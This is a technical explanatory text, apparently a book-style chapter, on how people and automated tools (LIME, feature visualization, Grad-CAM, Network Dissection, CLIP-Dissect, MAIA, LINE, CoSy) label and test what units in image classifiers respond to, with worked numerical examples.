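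The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Better classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored not far above 0.5 and that people would find almost impossible to interpret.

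A unit can have a high score without being useful for classification. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones.

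The score is also computed without a label. A high score means only that the most activating photographs look alike, so a unit whose exemplars all show a quill beside an ink bottle will score well whichever of the two it responds to. A low score is still a useful warning that no short label is likely to fit.

Later measures differ in what they count as interpretable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* proposes separate measures of how clear a unit's concept is, how polysemantic the unit is and how similar two concepts are. In user studies, these measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. Among convolutional networks, the smaller and less accurate ones were less interpretable, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score generally falls as accuracy rises. The two studies used different networks and measures, so neither refutes the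 other, but a claim that good classifiers are harder to interpret depends on the measure.

Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and interpretability in six transformers, but their description of the two as largely independent is too strong. For ImageNet classification, accuracy correlated negatively with all three of their interpretability scores, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.60. Correlations of this size aren't statistically significant with only six networks, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong relationship.

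### How a reader comes to believe a label

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and overvalue evidence that supports an existing belief. For example, a researcher might see that a feature has a large weight for "quill" and so expect feathers. The feature visualization shows barbed, wispy texture that could be feathers, and LIME highlights the quill in the feature's top photograph. The researcher labels the feature "feather" without testing it on images of ferns or penguins, and later chooses it for a figure because its pictures are so clear.

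Each step is plausible, but no experiment has followed labellers through the whole process, and the evidence for the individual steps varies in strength.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that researchers inspecting images may see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test, and may cherry-pick examples without intending to. Their paper is an argument, with no experiment on confirmation bias. Its strongest evidence comes from saliency maps, which use gradients to mark the pixels that influence an answer. In a 2018 study that they describe, Adebayo and colleagues found that several kinds of map looked nearly the same after randomizing the network's weights. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People expect an explanation to follow the edges of objects, so such a map looks right even when it has nothing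 to do with what the network learned.

People can make a similar mistake with LIME, because the segmentation algorithm, not the network, sets the outlines of its patches. A highlight that closely follows a quill's edge is therefore not evidence that the feature responds to the quill's shape.

*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that people accept explanations too readily. They tested four ways of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found about 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible classes, they picked the correct one only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Kim and colleagues interpret the first result as confirmation bias, but participants may instead have made the different error of assuming that a classifier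 is usually right. The study didn't include LIME or feature visualization, and it concerned class predictions, so its numbers may not apply to labels for units.

Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe a feature and then rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They scored how well each description matched the feature's exemplars and how well different people's descriptions agreed. They wanted to distinguish ambiguous features, where people disagree and know they are unsure, from features that people confidently misinterpret.

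Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, yet DINOv2 came last for locating features and for agreement between descriptions, and second to last for how well descriptions matched the exemplars. ViT-B, the easiest network to locate features in, had a confidence of 3.61. These results show that a labeller's sense of having understood a feature is a poor guide to whether other people would describe it the same way. The differences in confidence are too small to show that worse understanding makes people more confident.

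Confidence is sometimes more informative. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, and they were more often highly confident when they answered correctly. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that a researcher labelling real units never gets.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, showed that it can also correct a mistaken belief. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to use snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

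Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or background. After seeing the LIME highlights, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

This is a large change in LIME's favour, but the students saw the same predictions twice, and no comparison group looked again without the highlights. Some might have noticed the snow anyway, as almost half had the first time. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether the highlights would make people suspicious of that too. And snow is an easy case because it doesn't overlap with the animal, so the students never had to choose between several labels for the same patch.

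The claim that labellers stop looking for counterexamples rests mainly on inference. The usual procedure of looking at a unit's top exemplars doesn't supply any counterexamples, so a labeller has to make an effort to find them. A calculation shows what the omission costs. Suppose a labeller gives "feathers" a probability of 0.7 and "fine strands" 0.3. Another quill photograph will excite the unit under either label, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged, and so would a hundred more. Now suppose that a fern would excite the unit with probability 0.1 if it detects feathers and 0.9 if it detects fine strands. If the fern does excite it, the probability of "feathers" becomes

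$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21$$

If the fern doesn't excite it, the probability rises to about 0.95. One photograph chosen to separate the labels is more useful for deciding between them than any number of photographs that fit both.

Borowski and colleagues' comparison suggests that showing hand-picked channels inflates readers' impression of clarity only slightly, at least in the easy task. But the 2024 scores differ enough between units that selection could mislead readers. Readers shown only the 42 clearest units of GoogLeNet would expect near-perfect predictions, yet for the 42 least clear units, people's predictions are close to chance.

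The clearest units may also not be the most important. Leavitt and Morcos describe work in which networks relied no more on units that strongly favoured one class than on units with no obvious preference. In their own experiment, they penalised such class preferences during training and found that networks did not need most of them and were sometimes more accurate without them. These studies concern selectivity for whole classes, so a unit that responds to feathers across many classes could still be both clear and important.

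### Safeguards

The simplest way to keep labellers from seeing the class they expect is to hide its name, as Wong and colleagues did in their guessing study. They didn't run the same task with the names shown, so nobody knows how much difference this made, but it takes almost no extra effort. When labelling a feature of a sparse decision layer, one person can prepare the pictures and another, who doesn't know which classes use the feature, can write the label. Hiding the name won't help if the pictures make the class obvious, as nine exemplars of quills would, so the exemplars should come from several classes where possible.

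Instructions can introduce expectations too, so Zimmermann and colleagues avoided telling participants in 2023 to look for colours or shapes.

Choosing units at random prevents selection for clarity. But convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers, so sampling from the full list would give mostly late units. The 2023 study instead picked a random layer first and then a random unit within it. A paper can still illustrate its best cases if it also reports the results for a random sample.

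Controls show how much of a result comes from the unit's own pictures. An experiment can omit the pictures, as in the patch task, or substitute ones that carry no information about the unit, as Colin and colleagues did. In the patch task, people scored 67 per cent with the pictures, which would look like moderate understanding if people had not also reached 60 per cent without seeing anything about the unit. A single labeller can mix in some pictures from a network with random weights or, for LIME, highlights on randomly chosen patches. If the labeller names these as readily as the real ones, the names reflect the labeller's imagination more than the network.

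Zhou and colleagues combined several of these precautions when they compared EnergyDPS, their diffusion-based method, with two others. They chose features at random, hid which method had produced each set of pictures, and asked raters to describe in their own words what the pictures shared. They then measured how similar the descriptions were, giving more weight to those with higher clarity ratings. Hiding the method protects against raters favouring one by name. However, raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if six people all see feathers in pictures of fine strands.

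The remaining safeguard is to write down a prediction before looking at the answer. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of units that respond to curves. The hypothesis that such units exist is weak, because finding a few reveals little about how the network works. A stronger hypothesis is that removing them will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing the more selective units will reduce it more. This hypothesis also needs a rival, such as the idea that the network represents curves as a pattern across many units, which predicts that removing the pattern will reduce accuracy more than removing the individual units.

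*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar conditions for using an interpretation to find faults in a model. The unit must be stable, the effect of intervening on it must be predictable, and the researcher must have clear criteria for success and failure. The paper finds that studies with interventions come closer to this standard than studies based on intuition, but current causal methods often fall short of it.

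To test the label "feathers", a labeller could collect 20 pairs of photographs, each with feathers in only one picture, and predict that this picture will activate the unit more. They could decide in advance that fewer than 15 correct predictions would count against the label. If the label were unrelated to the unit, 15 or more predictions would be correct by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

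A wrong label can still pass the test if the pairs are poorly chosen. In the invented table of eight photographs, four show feathers and four don't, which makes 16 possible pairs of one with feathers and one without. The wrong label, "feathers", predicts 13 of them (81 per cent) correctly, so it would usually pass. The labeller therefore has to name the most plausible rival label first and then choose pairs on which the two labels disagree, such as ferns against penguins, because "feathers" gets all of those wrong.

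## When the methods disagree about a feature

Feature visualization and LIME sometimes suggest different labels for the same feature, so labellers don't always have to invent a rival label themselves. Suppose a unit's visualization shows fine parallel strokes all over the image, and the labeller writes "stripes". LIME, run on the photograph that activates the unit most, highlights the wing of a jay, so the labeller writes "bird". Both methods may have worked perfectly, even though one seems to have failed.

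### How both can be right

Suppose the unit averages the strength of fine strokes across 49 positions. Gradient ascent searches for the highest activation over all possible images, so it fills every position with strokes at full strength, and the activation reaches 1.

In the photograph, only the wing has strokes. They cover 12 positions at a strength of 0.8, so the activation is 12 × 0.8 / 49, or about 0.20. If the wing is one superpixel, replacing it with its mean colour removes the strokes and reduces the activation to zero. Replacing any other superpixel leaves the activation unchanged. LIME fits a linear model around this one photograph, so it gives the wing a coefficient of about 0.20 and every other superpixel a coefficient of 0.

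Both results are correct. The visualization shows a texture but not where it occurs in photographs. LIME marks part of a bird, but it doesn't show whether the feature responds to the bird itself or to the region's outline, colour or texture, so the labeller guessed "bird".

A unit that really responds to birds' wings could produce the same two pictures. The optimisation might raise its activation by covering the image with feather barbs, which look like fine strokes, and LIME would again highlight the wing. Studying the two pictures more closely won't tell these units apart.

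Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a similar point about attribution methods in general in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Each method depends on choices, such as what replaces a missing feature and which altered inputs count as nearby, so two methods can differ because they compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which one is correct is usually "ill-posed". That is reasonable for the size of the wing's coefficient but not for labels, because whether the unit responds to corduroy is a matter of fact, regardless of which method suggested the label.

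### Images that would decide between "stripes" and "bird"

| Image | If the activation is high | If the activation is low |
|---|---|---|
| Corduroy with ridges as fine as the strokes | Strokes are enough without a bird | Strokes alone are not enough |
| White swan with no visible strokes | A bird is enough without strokes | A bird alone is not enough |
| The jay, with the strokes on its wing blurred | The wing's shape or colour matters | The strokes matter |
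| The jay with a blurred wing and the strokes copied onto the branch | Strokes count anywhere | Strokes count only on the wing |
| Woven basket with crossing strokes | "Fine texture" may fit better than "stripes" | The strokes may have to be parallel |

When one method suggests "stripes" and the other suggests "bird", images of corduroy (stripes without a bird) and a swan (a bird without stripes) can help decide between them. If only the corduroy activates the unit, "stripes" is the better label, and if only the swan does, "bird" is. If both do, the unit may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something the two images share, such as soft shading.

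If neither strokes alone nor a bird alone excites the unit, it may need both together. Photographs of other birds with barred wings would test this. If those don't excite it either, the jay excited it for some other reason, and both labels are wrong.

The tests in the last two rows depend on earlier results. Copying the strokes onto the branch is informative only if blurring them lowered the activation, and showing the unit the basket is informative only if the corduroy excited it.

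The scale of the strokes also matters. A zebra's stripes may be 20 pixels apart, while the strokes in the visualization are 4 pixels apart. A unit tuned to fine strokes would not respond to the zebra, and the labeller would wrongly reject "stripes". Each row therefore needs several photographs, and the labeller should decide beforehand what counts as a high activation. Editing the jays keeps almost everything else the same, but it can leave traces that the photographs of corduroy and swans don't contain.

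### Hidden units: Gale and colleagues

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of deciding what a hidden unit responds to, including feature visualization but not LIME. They mainly studied AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, and recorded how 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers responded to 721,536 correctly classified photographs.

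One measure, *precision*, is the largest share of a unit's 60 most activating photographs that belong to a single class. Another, *CCMAS*, compares the unit's average activation for a class, $\mu_A$, with its average for all other photographs, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The label "monarch butterfly" fits one unit's top photographs, but not its response to monarchs in general. Monarchs appeared in 59 of the top 60 photographs, and the unit's CCMAS was 0.92. However, those 59 were only about 5 per cent of the dataset's 1,241 monarch photographs, and the unit's activation was zero for another 72.

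Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, and report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something else. The unit is a poor butterfly detector, but it does favour butterflies, and the figure is so high partly because monarchs make up only 0.17 per cent of the photographs. A unit that responded to 90 per cent of monarchs and 8 per cent of other photographs would separate the two equally well by their measure, yet about 98 per cent of the photographs it responded to would not show a monarch.

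The measures also rank units differently. Precision and CCMAS had a correlation of 0.38, and the other pairs of selectivity measures had correlations between 0.09 and 0.30. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS (0.94) had a precision of only 0.11, here calculated from its top 100 photographs.

Gale and colleagues visualized each unit with 100 synthetic images, using an image generator as the prior. Five or six people looked at each set and named any object, animal or place the images had in common. If at least 80 per cent of them named one, the researchers compared the names with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most and with the class whose photographs activated it most on average.

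| Layer | Units where people saw a common object | Names that matched each other | Names that matched the top photograph | Names that matched the top class on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3 | 89.5 | 34.1 | 0 |
| First fully connected layer | 3.1 | 80.4 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| Output layer | 59.3 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.6 |

In the hidden layers, people mostly agreed about what the synthetic images showed, but the names they gave usually didn't match the photographs. For one convolutional unit, they said "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". This can happen if a few dogs activate the unit very strongly and most monitors activate it moderately.

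The low match rates have two causes besides real disagreement. Only about 11 convolutional units passed the 80 per cent threshold, so 34 per cent of them is about four units. The instructions also told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A set of images that clearly showed stripes would therefore have counted as having nothing in common, and ImageNet has no "stripes" class. As a result, the study can't show how often a visualization and a photograph suggest the same texture.

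The methods agree closely on units in the output layer because training ties each of these units to one class. A labeller who tests a visualization method on class scores will probably overestimate how well it works on hidden units.

### Final predictions: Krishna and colleagues

Most measurements of disagreement concern attributions for a network's final output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought that raw importance values from different methods could not be compared. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

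Krishna and colleagues defined six metrics based on these concerns. Suppose one method gives the sky −5, the wing +4 and the beak +2, while another gives the sky +5, the beak +3 and the wing +2. Both methods rank the sky first because ranking ignores the sign. The table shows the scores for this pair, and for LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs.

| Metric | What it measures | Invented pair | LIME and KernelSHAP |
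|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 | 0.93 |

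The photographs were 1,449 test images from PASCAL VOC, and the network was a ResNet-18. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to masked copies of a photograph. Its weights are chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a total among contributors.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, but two methods that score individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on whether the methods score patches or pixels.

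LIME and KernelSHAP probably also agreed partly because they used the same superpixels, hid them in similar ways and fitted the same kind of model. The superpixels came from PASCAL's object outlines, which probably left few patches to rank. If a photograph has only five patches, any two top-five lists contain the same patches, so feature agreement is 1. By contrast, integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a reference image, while SmoothGrad uses gradients alone. On the study's tabular data, methods that multiply by the input agreed with one another, as did methods that don't, but the two groups disagreed.

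### LIME and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a common alternative to LIME for convolutional networks. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, it calculates how much the class score would rise if that channel became more active. It then adds up the channels' activation maps, using these numbers as weights, and keeps only the positive values.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, a 2026 pilot study, measured how far attribution maps from different methods overlap on images of blood smears. Grad-CAM and LIME had a Jaccard overlap of 0.63 and a rank correlation of 0.57. If the two marked regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.63 means that they share about 77 per cent of their area. LIME and SHAP overlapped by only 0.54. For one parasite, Grad-CAM marked a staining artefact at the edge of the image, LIME marked the parasite's cytoplasm, and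 SHAP spread its attribution widely.

In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) measured which method people preferred. They trained a network to list the LEGO bricks in a photograph, then showed ten people ten pairs of explanations and asked which explanation in each pair made them trust the network more. The participants chose Grad-CAM over LIME 80 per cent of the time.

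This is weak evidence of which method was more accurate. Participants didn't know which brick the network had predicted, so they couldn't judge whether a highlight was in the right place. The network also performed poorly. It was right about whether a brick was present 84.7 per cent of the time, but photographs showed at most 10 of the 85 types, so answering "absent" every time would score at least 88 per cent. LIME's unconvincing highlights may have accurately reflected the network's poor performance. Cian and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and recommend using both methods.

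These studies of Grad-CAM concern final predictions, but the method is especially simple for a deep feature of ResNet-50. The feature is the average of one activation map, so only that map gets a weight above zero, and Grad-CAM returns the map itself. A labeller can therefore compare LIME's highlight with the activation map, which takes a single pass through the network to compute. The outlines needn't match exactly, because each cell of the map can depend on pixels well outside its own square.

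### The same method on different networks

Attributions from the same method can also differ between networks. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson froze six pretrained networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. They repeated the training ten times per network, with different random seeds and training splits.

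Within one network, the ten versions gave similar maps, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME and 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM. Between networks, agreement was low to moderate for Grad-CAM, weak for LIME, and close to zero for a method that covers small squares of pixels. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that we can't tell which cues people use just because a network predicts their judgements well.

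The networks' predictions had correlations of 0.50 to 0.63 with people's ratings. Even two networks at 0.62 could behave quite differently, since the correlation between their predictions could be anything from −0.23 to 1. The two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely from cues to image quality, while the others relied on these cues less. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect real differences in how the networks work. Some may also be error, since LIME's linear models accounted for only 44 to 60 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs, on average.

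*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) removes the first of these doubts by comparing models that make the same predictions. The models' SHAP attributions still differed. Both studies concern final predictions, but the result also matters for labels, because two networks classifying jays equally well is no reason to expect that both have a unit for stripes.

### Average, choose or withhold the label

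*Averaging the methods* doesn't work for the jay because a synthetic image and a highlighted photograph have no useful average. Averaging heatmaps reduces random error, so the average of four LIME runs with different seeds has half the sampling error of one run. But if one method gives the wing 0.8 and the sky 0, and another gives the wing 0 and the sky 0.8, the average gives each 0.4. This makes the wing and sky look equally important, though neither method scored them equally.

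Re Depaolini and Hasson benefited from averaging the predictions of several networks, not their maps. The combined predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best single network. The networks' errors partly cancelled because they all predicted the same ratings, whereas methods that compute different quantities have no common target.

A more cautious way to combine attributions is a consensus partial order, which *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* mentions as an earlier proposal for models that disagree. Applied to explanation methods, it would keep only the comparisons on which the methods agree. If two methods rank the wing above the branch but disagree about the beak, the beak stays unranked. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that explanation methods agree more. This changes the network under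 study, and because the network was trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Choosing the method that scores best on a stated test is better than the common practice of choosing by habit. Of 14 people in Krishna and colleagues' survey who had met disagreements between methods at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed a metric such as fidelity. When participants saw conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it better matched their intuition. Choosing on that basis invites confirmation bias.

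But which method comes out best depends on the test. Grad-CAM would win on trust in the LEGO study, while a test of overlap with hand-marked parasites would favour whichever method marks what people expect. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. *Position* (2026) adds that the rankings in one well-known benchmark varied by dataset, and cites a theoretical result that no single attribution method can be faithful everywhere. It makes more sense for a labeller to test the labels than the methods, as in the corduroy and swan examples, where the result doesn't depend on which method is better in general.

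When a feature visualization and a LIME highlight suggest different labels, such as "stripes" and "bird", it is best to start by treating the label as underdetermined. The labeller records both words and looks for images that contain one but not the other. A few such photographs may settle the matter.

Some disagreements may come from the methods' settings rather than from the feature. LIME's highlight can change with the segmentation, and a visualization can change with the prior. If a new random seed moves the highlight from the wing to the branch, the labeller should fix that instability before interpreting the disagreement. If LIME's linear model fits poorly, the labeller should also question the highlight before doubting the label.

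### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose instead that both methods had suggested "feather". How much the second suggestion adds depends on how independent the methods are. Say that each method suggests "feather" with probability 0.8 if the label is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, and that the labeller initially thinks the label is 50 per cent likely to be right. One method's suggestion raises this to 67 per cent, and a second, independent suggestion raises it to 80 per cent. If the second method always repeats the first, the probability stays at 67 per cent.

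Methods can agree because they share exemplars. Labellers usually run LIME on the unit's natural exemplars, and VITAL and Feature Accentuation can use the same photographs. Any agreement between the three may then reflect only the choice of photographs. A visualization that starts from noise is more independent of LIME, although its prior may still come from similar photographs. Even then, both methods cover the top of the unit's range, so their agreement supports only a claim about what activates the unit most strongly.

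The two methods can also seem to agree because the same person interprets both. Someone who has just seen LIME highlight a wing will tend to see feather barbs in the visualization's strokes and report that the methods agree. Wong and colleagues' panels show both aids to the same reader, so we can't tell from a reader's label whether each aid would have suggested it alone. Two people can avoid this problem if one sees only the visualization, the other sees only the highlights, and each writes a label before they compare. Gale and colleagues' participants named synthetic images without seeing the unit's photographs, and their names matched the top photograph for only about a quarter to a third of the hidden units that people found recognisable. A single reader who saw both pictures would probably have reported more agreement.

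## Automatic labelling and tests of a written label

A program can replace the person who labels units by looking at pictures. It can label thousands of units and applies the same rule to each, so its labels don't depend on who looks at the pictures or which picture they see first. But the rule limits the available words and defines what counts as a match, so an automatic label needs testing as much as a human one.

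### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as a program that marks one region of every image. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines existing collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, or labelled whole images with a scene or texture. Every pixel also has one of 11 colour names. The method labels a unit in four steps:

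1. Run the network on Broden and find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every activation map.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked regions $M$ with the concept's regions $L$ across the dataset:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

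4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is called *intersection over union* (IoU), another name for the Jaccard coefficient. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 600 pixels, feathers cover 1,000, and the two overlap in 400. Together they cover 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,200, or 0.33. If ferns cover 300 pixels and share 90 with the unit's regions, their IoU is 90/810, or 0.11. Both concepts pass the cut-off, but the method keeps only "feather".

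The cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share 8 per cent of their area. However, the fixed threshold in step 1 keeps scores low. If grey covers 10 per cent of all pixels, a unit that is active only on grey can score at most about 0.05, because its active regions cover only 0.5 per cent.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with crowdworkers, who saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test included only units that people had already been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few suitable words for simple colours and textures.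 The workers saw only the strongest responses, so their approval supports a label only as a description of those responses.

The method can only produce words that are in Broden. Even when it finds a good match, its word may differ from the one a person would choose. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Feucht and Bau describe a later version in which a segmentation model finds the concepts, so nobody has to outline them by hand. That model's mistakes then affect the labels too.

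### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units without outlines. It uses CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors that can be compared directly. The method scores how well each word on a list matches each probe image by taking the inner product of their vectors, and it records the unit's average activation on each image. It then chooses the word whose pattern of scores across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activations.

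The table applies this to four photographs from the invented fine-strands unit, with invented CLIP scores.

| Photograph | Activation | Match with "feathers" | Match with "fine strands" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill pen | 9.0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Fern | 6.4 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Penguin | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Red car | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

If similarity is measured by correlation, "feathers" scores 0.49 and "fine strands" scores 0.97. The method therefore picks "fine strands", the better label, as long as it is on the list and CLIP recognises fine strands in a fern.

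The choice of similarity measure can change the label. CLIP-Dissect usually uses a variant of WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information). In its basic form, WPMI averages the logarithm of the concept's probability over the images that strongly activate the unit, then subtracts the logarithm of the concept's overall probability. The subtraction prevents a word that fits every image from being chosen as the label. But under WPMI, the penguin counts only slightly against "feathers" because it barely activates the unit.

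### MAIA and LINE

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect choose a label from a fixed list after a single pass through the probe images. Newer systems use a language model to propose a label, test it on new images and revise it.

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a language model tools for running experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version to label features of a sparse autoencoder, and includes the instructions for it. The language model writes short programs that retrieve the most activating photographs, generate images from text, edit images, and return the unit's activation and activation map for any image. It is instructed to try one to three prompts or edits at a time and to update its hypotheses after each result. After 25 rounds, the system prompts it for a description and a short label. The original MAIA used a version of GPT-4 that accepts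 images, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which presents a later agent based on MAIA.

For the unit that responds to the jay's wing, such a system could generate images of corduroy and swans, or blur the strokes on the wing. But it would have to choose these experiments, and if it generated only images of jays, parrots and peacocks, every result would fit the label "bird".

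LINE follows a fixed procedure instead. Zaigrajew and colleagues begin by measuring the unit's response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five highest-scoring class names and five random ones form the initial scoreboard, after LINE has rescored them on generated images. Each round then has four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
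2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five images of the concept, varying the angle and lighting.
3. The network processes the images, and LINE records the unit's activations.
4. LINE adds the concept to the scoreboard with its average activation as its score.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept that covers the top three, and LINE scores it as well. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. For one unit, the scoreboard started with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and a later round added "weightlifting", which scored higher. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25 per cent of units, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name.

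LINE is a form of activation maximization that searches over words instead of pixels, so its score favours labels for whatever activates the unit most. If a unit responds to all fur but slightly more to long brown fur, "long-haired brown dog" will score higher than "fur".

### Two questions for any label

If a label is correct, new images of the concept should activate the unit and other images should not. Suppose a unit responds equally to all fur, and someone labels it "dog". Of 1,000 test photographs, 100 show furry dogs, 150 show other furry animals, 150 show animals without fur, and 600 show no animals. The unit is active on all 250 photographs with fur and on no others.

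| Label | Photographs that fit it | Share of these that activate the unit | Share of activating photographs that fit it | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 100% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Fur | 250 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 400 | 62.5% | 100% | 0.63 |

The label "dog" passes the first test because every dog activates the unit, but it fails the second because 150 of the 900 photographs without dogs (17 per cent) also activate it. A tester who chose photographs without dogs at random could easily miss this, since most of them don't activate the unit. The tester would find the mistake by including photographs of cats, rabbits and bears.

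"Animal" has the opposite problem, because the unit does not respond to fish or frogs. Only "fur" is high on both shares. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share precision and the second recall, while *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* swaps the two names.

### CoSy: testing a label on generated images

Photographs that match a label such as "curly dense coat" can be hard to find, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images instead. It gives the label to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the resulting images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. AUC is 0.5 for a label unrelated to the unit. The other score, MAD, is the difference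 between the two average activations, divided by the spread of the control activations.

The first test of CoSy used output units, whose correct labels are the class names. Across four networks, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random ones had between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is much easier than distinguishing related labels such as "fur" and "dog".

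CoSy can't distinguish those two labels in the invented example. Suppose the 1,000 photographs are the control set, every generated dog has fur, and equal activations count as half a win. Each generated image of a dog activates the unit more than the 750 inactive photographs do and as much as the 250 active ones, so the AUC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. Generated images of fur give the same AUC. MAD is also the same for both labels, because both sets of generated images activate the unit equally.

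Kopf and colleagues also compared labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. In ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT, which has an advantage because it searches for the label with the highest AUC. MILAN, which trains a captioning model on descriptions written by people, scored 0.44. Its labels included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so some of them may be better than their scores suggest. In ResNet-18, all methods generally scored lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simpler patterns that are hard to describe.

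### Which scores fail, and why

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label. They started with a correct label, recorded as a list of the images that fit it, and altered the list in two ways. The *missing labels test* randomly removes half of the images, which makes the label too specific. The *extra labels test* adds about as many wrong images as there are correct ones, which makes the label too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units for which each score fell, averaged over vision and language models.

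| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Share of activating images that fit the label | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Share of fitting images that activate the unit | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
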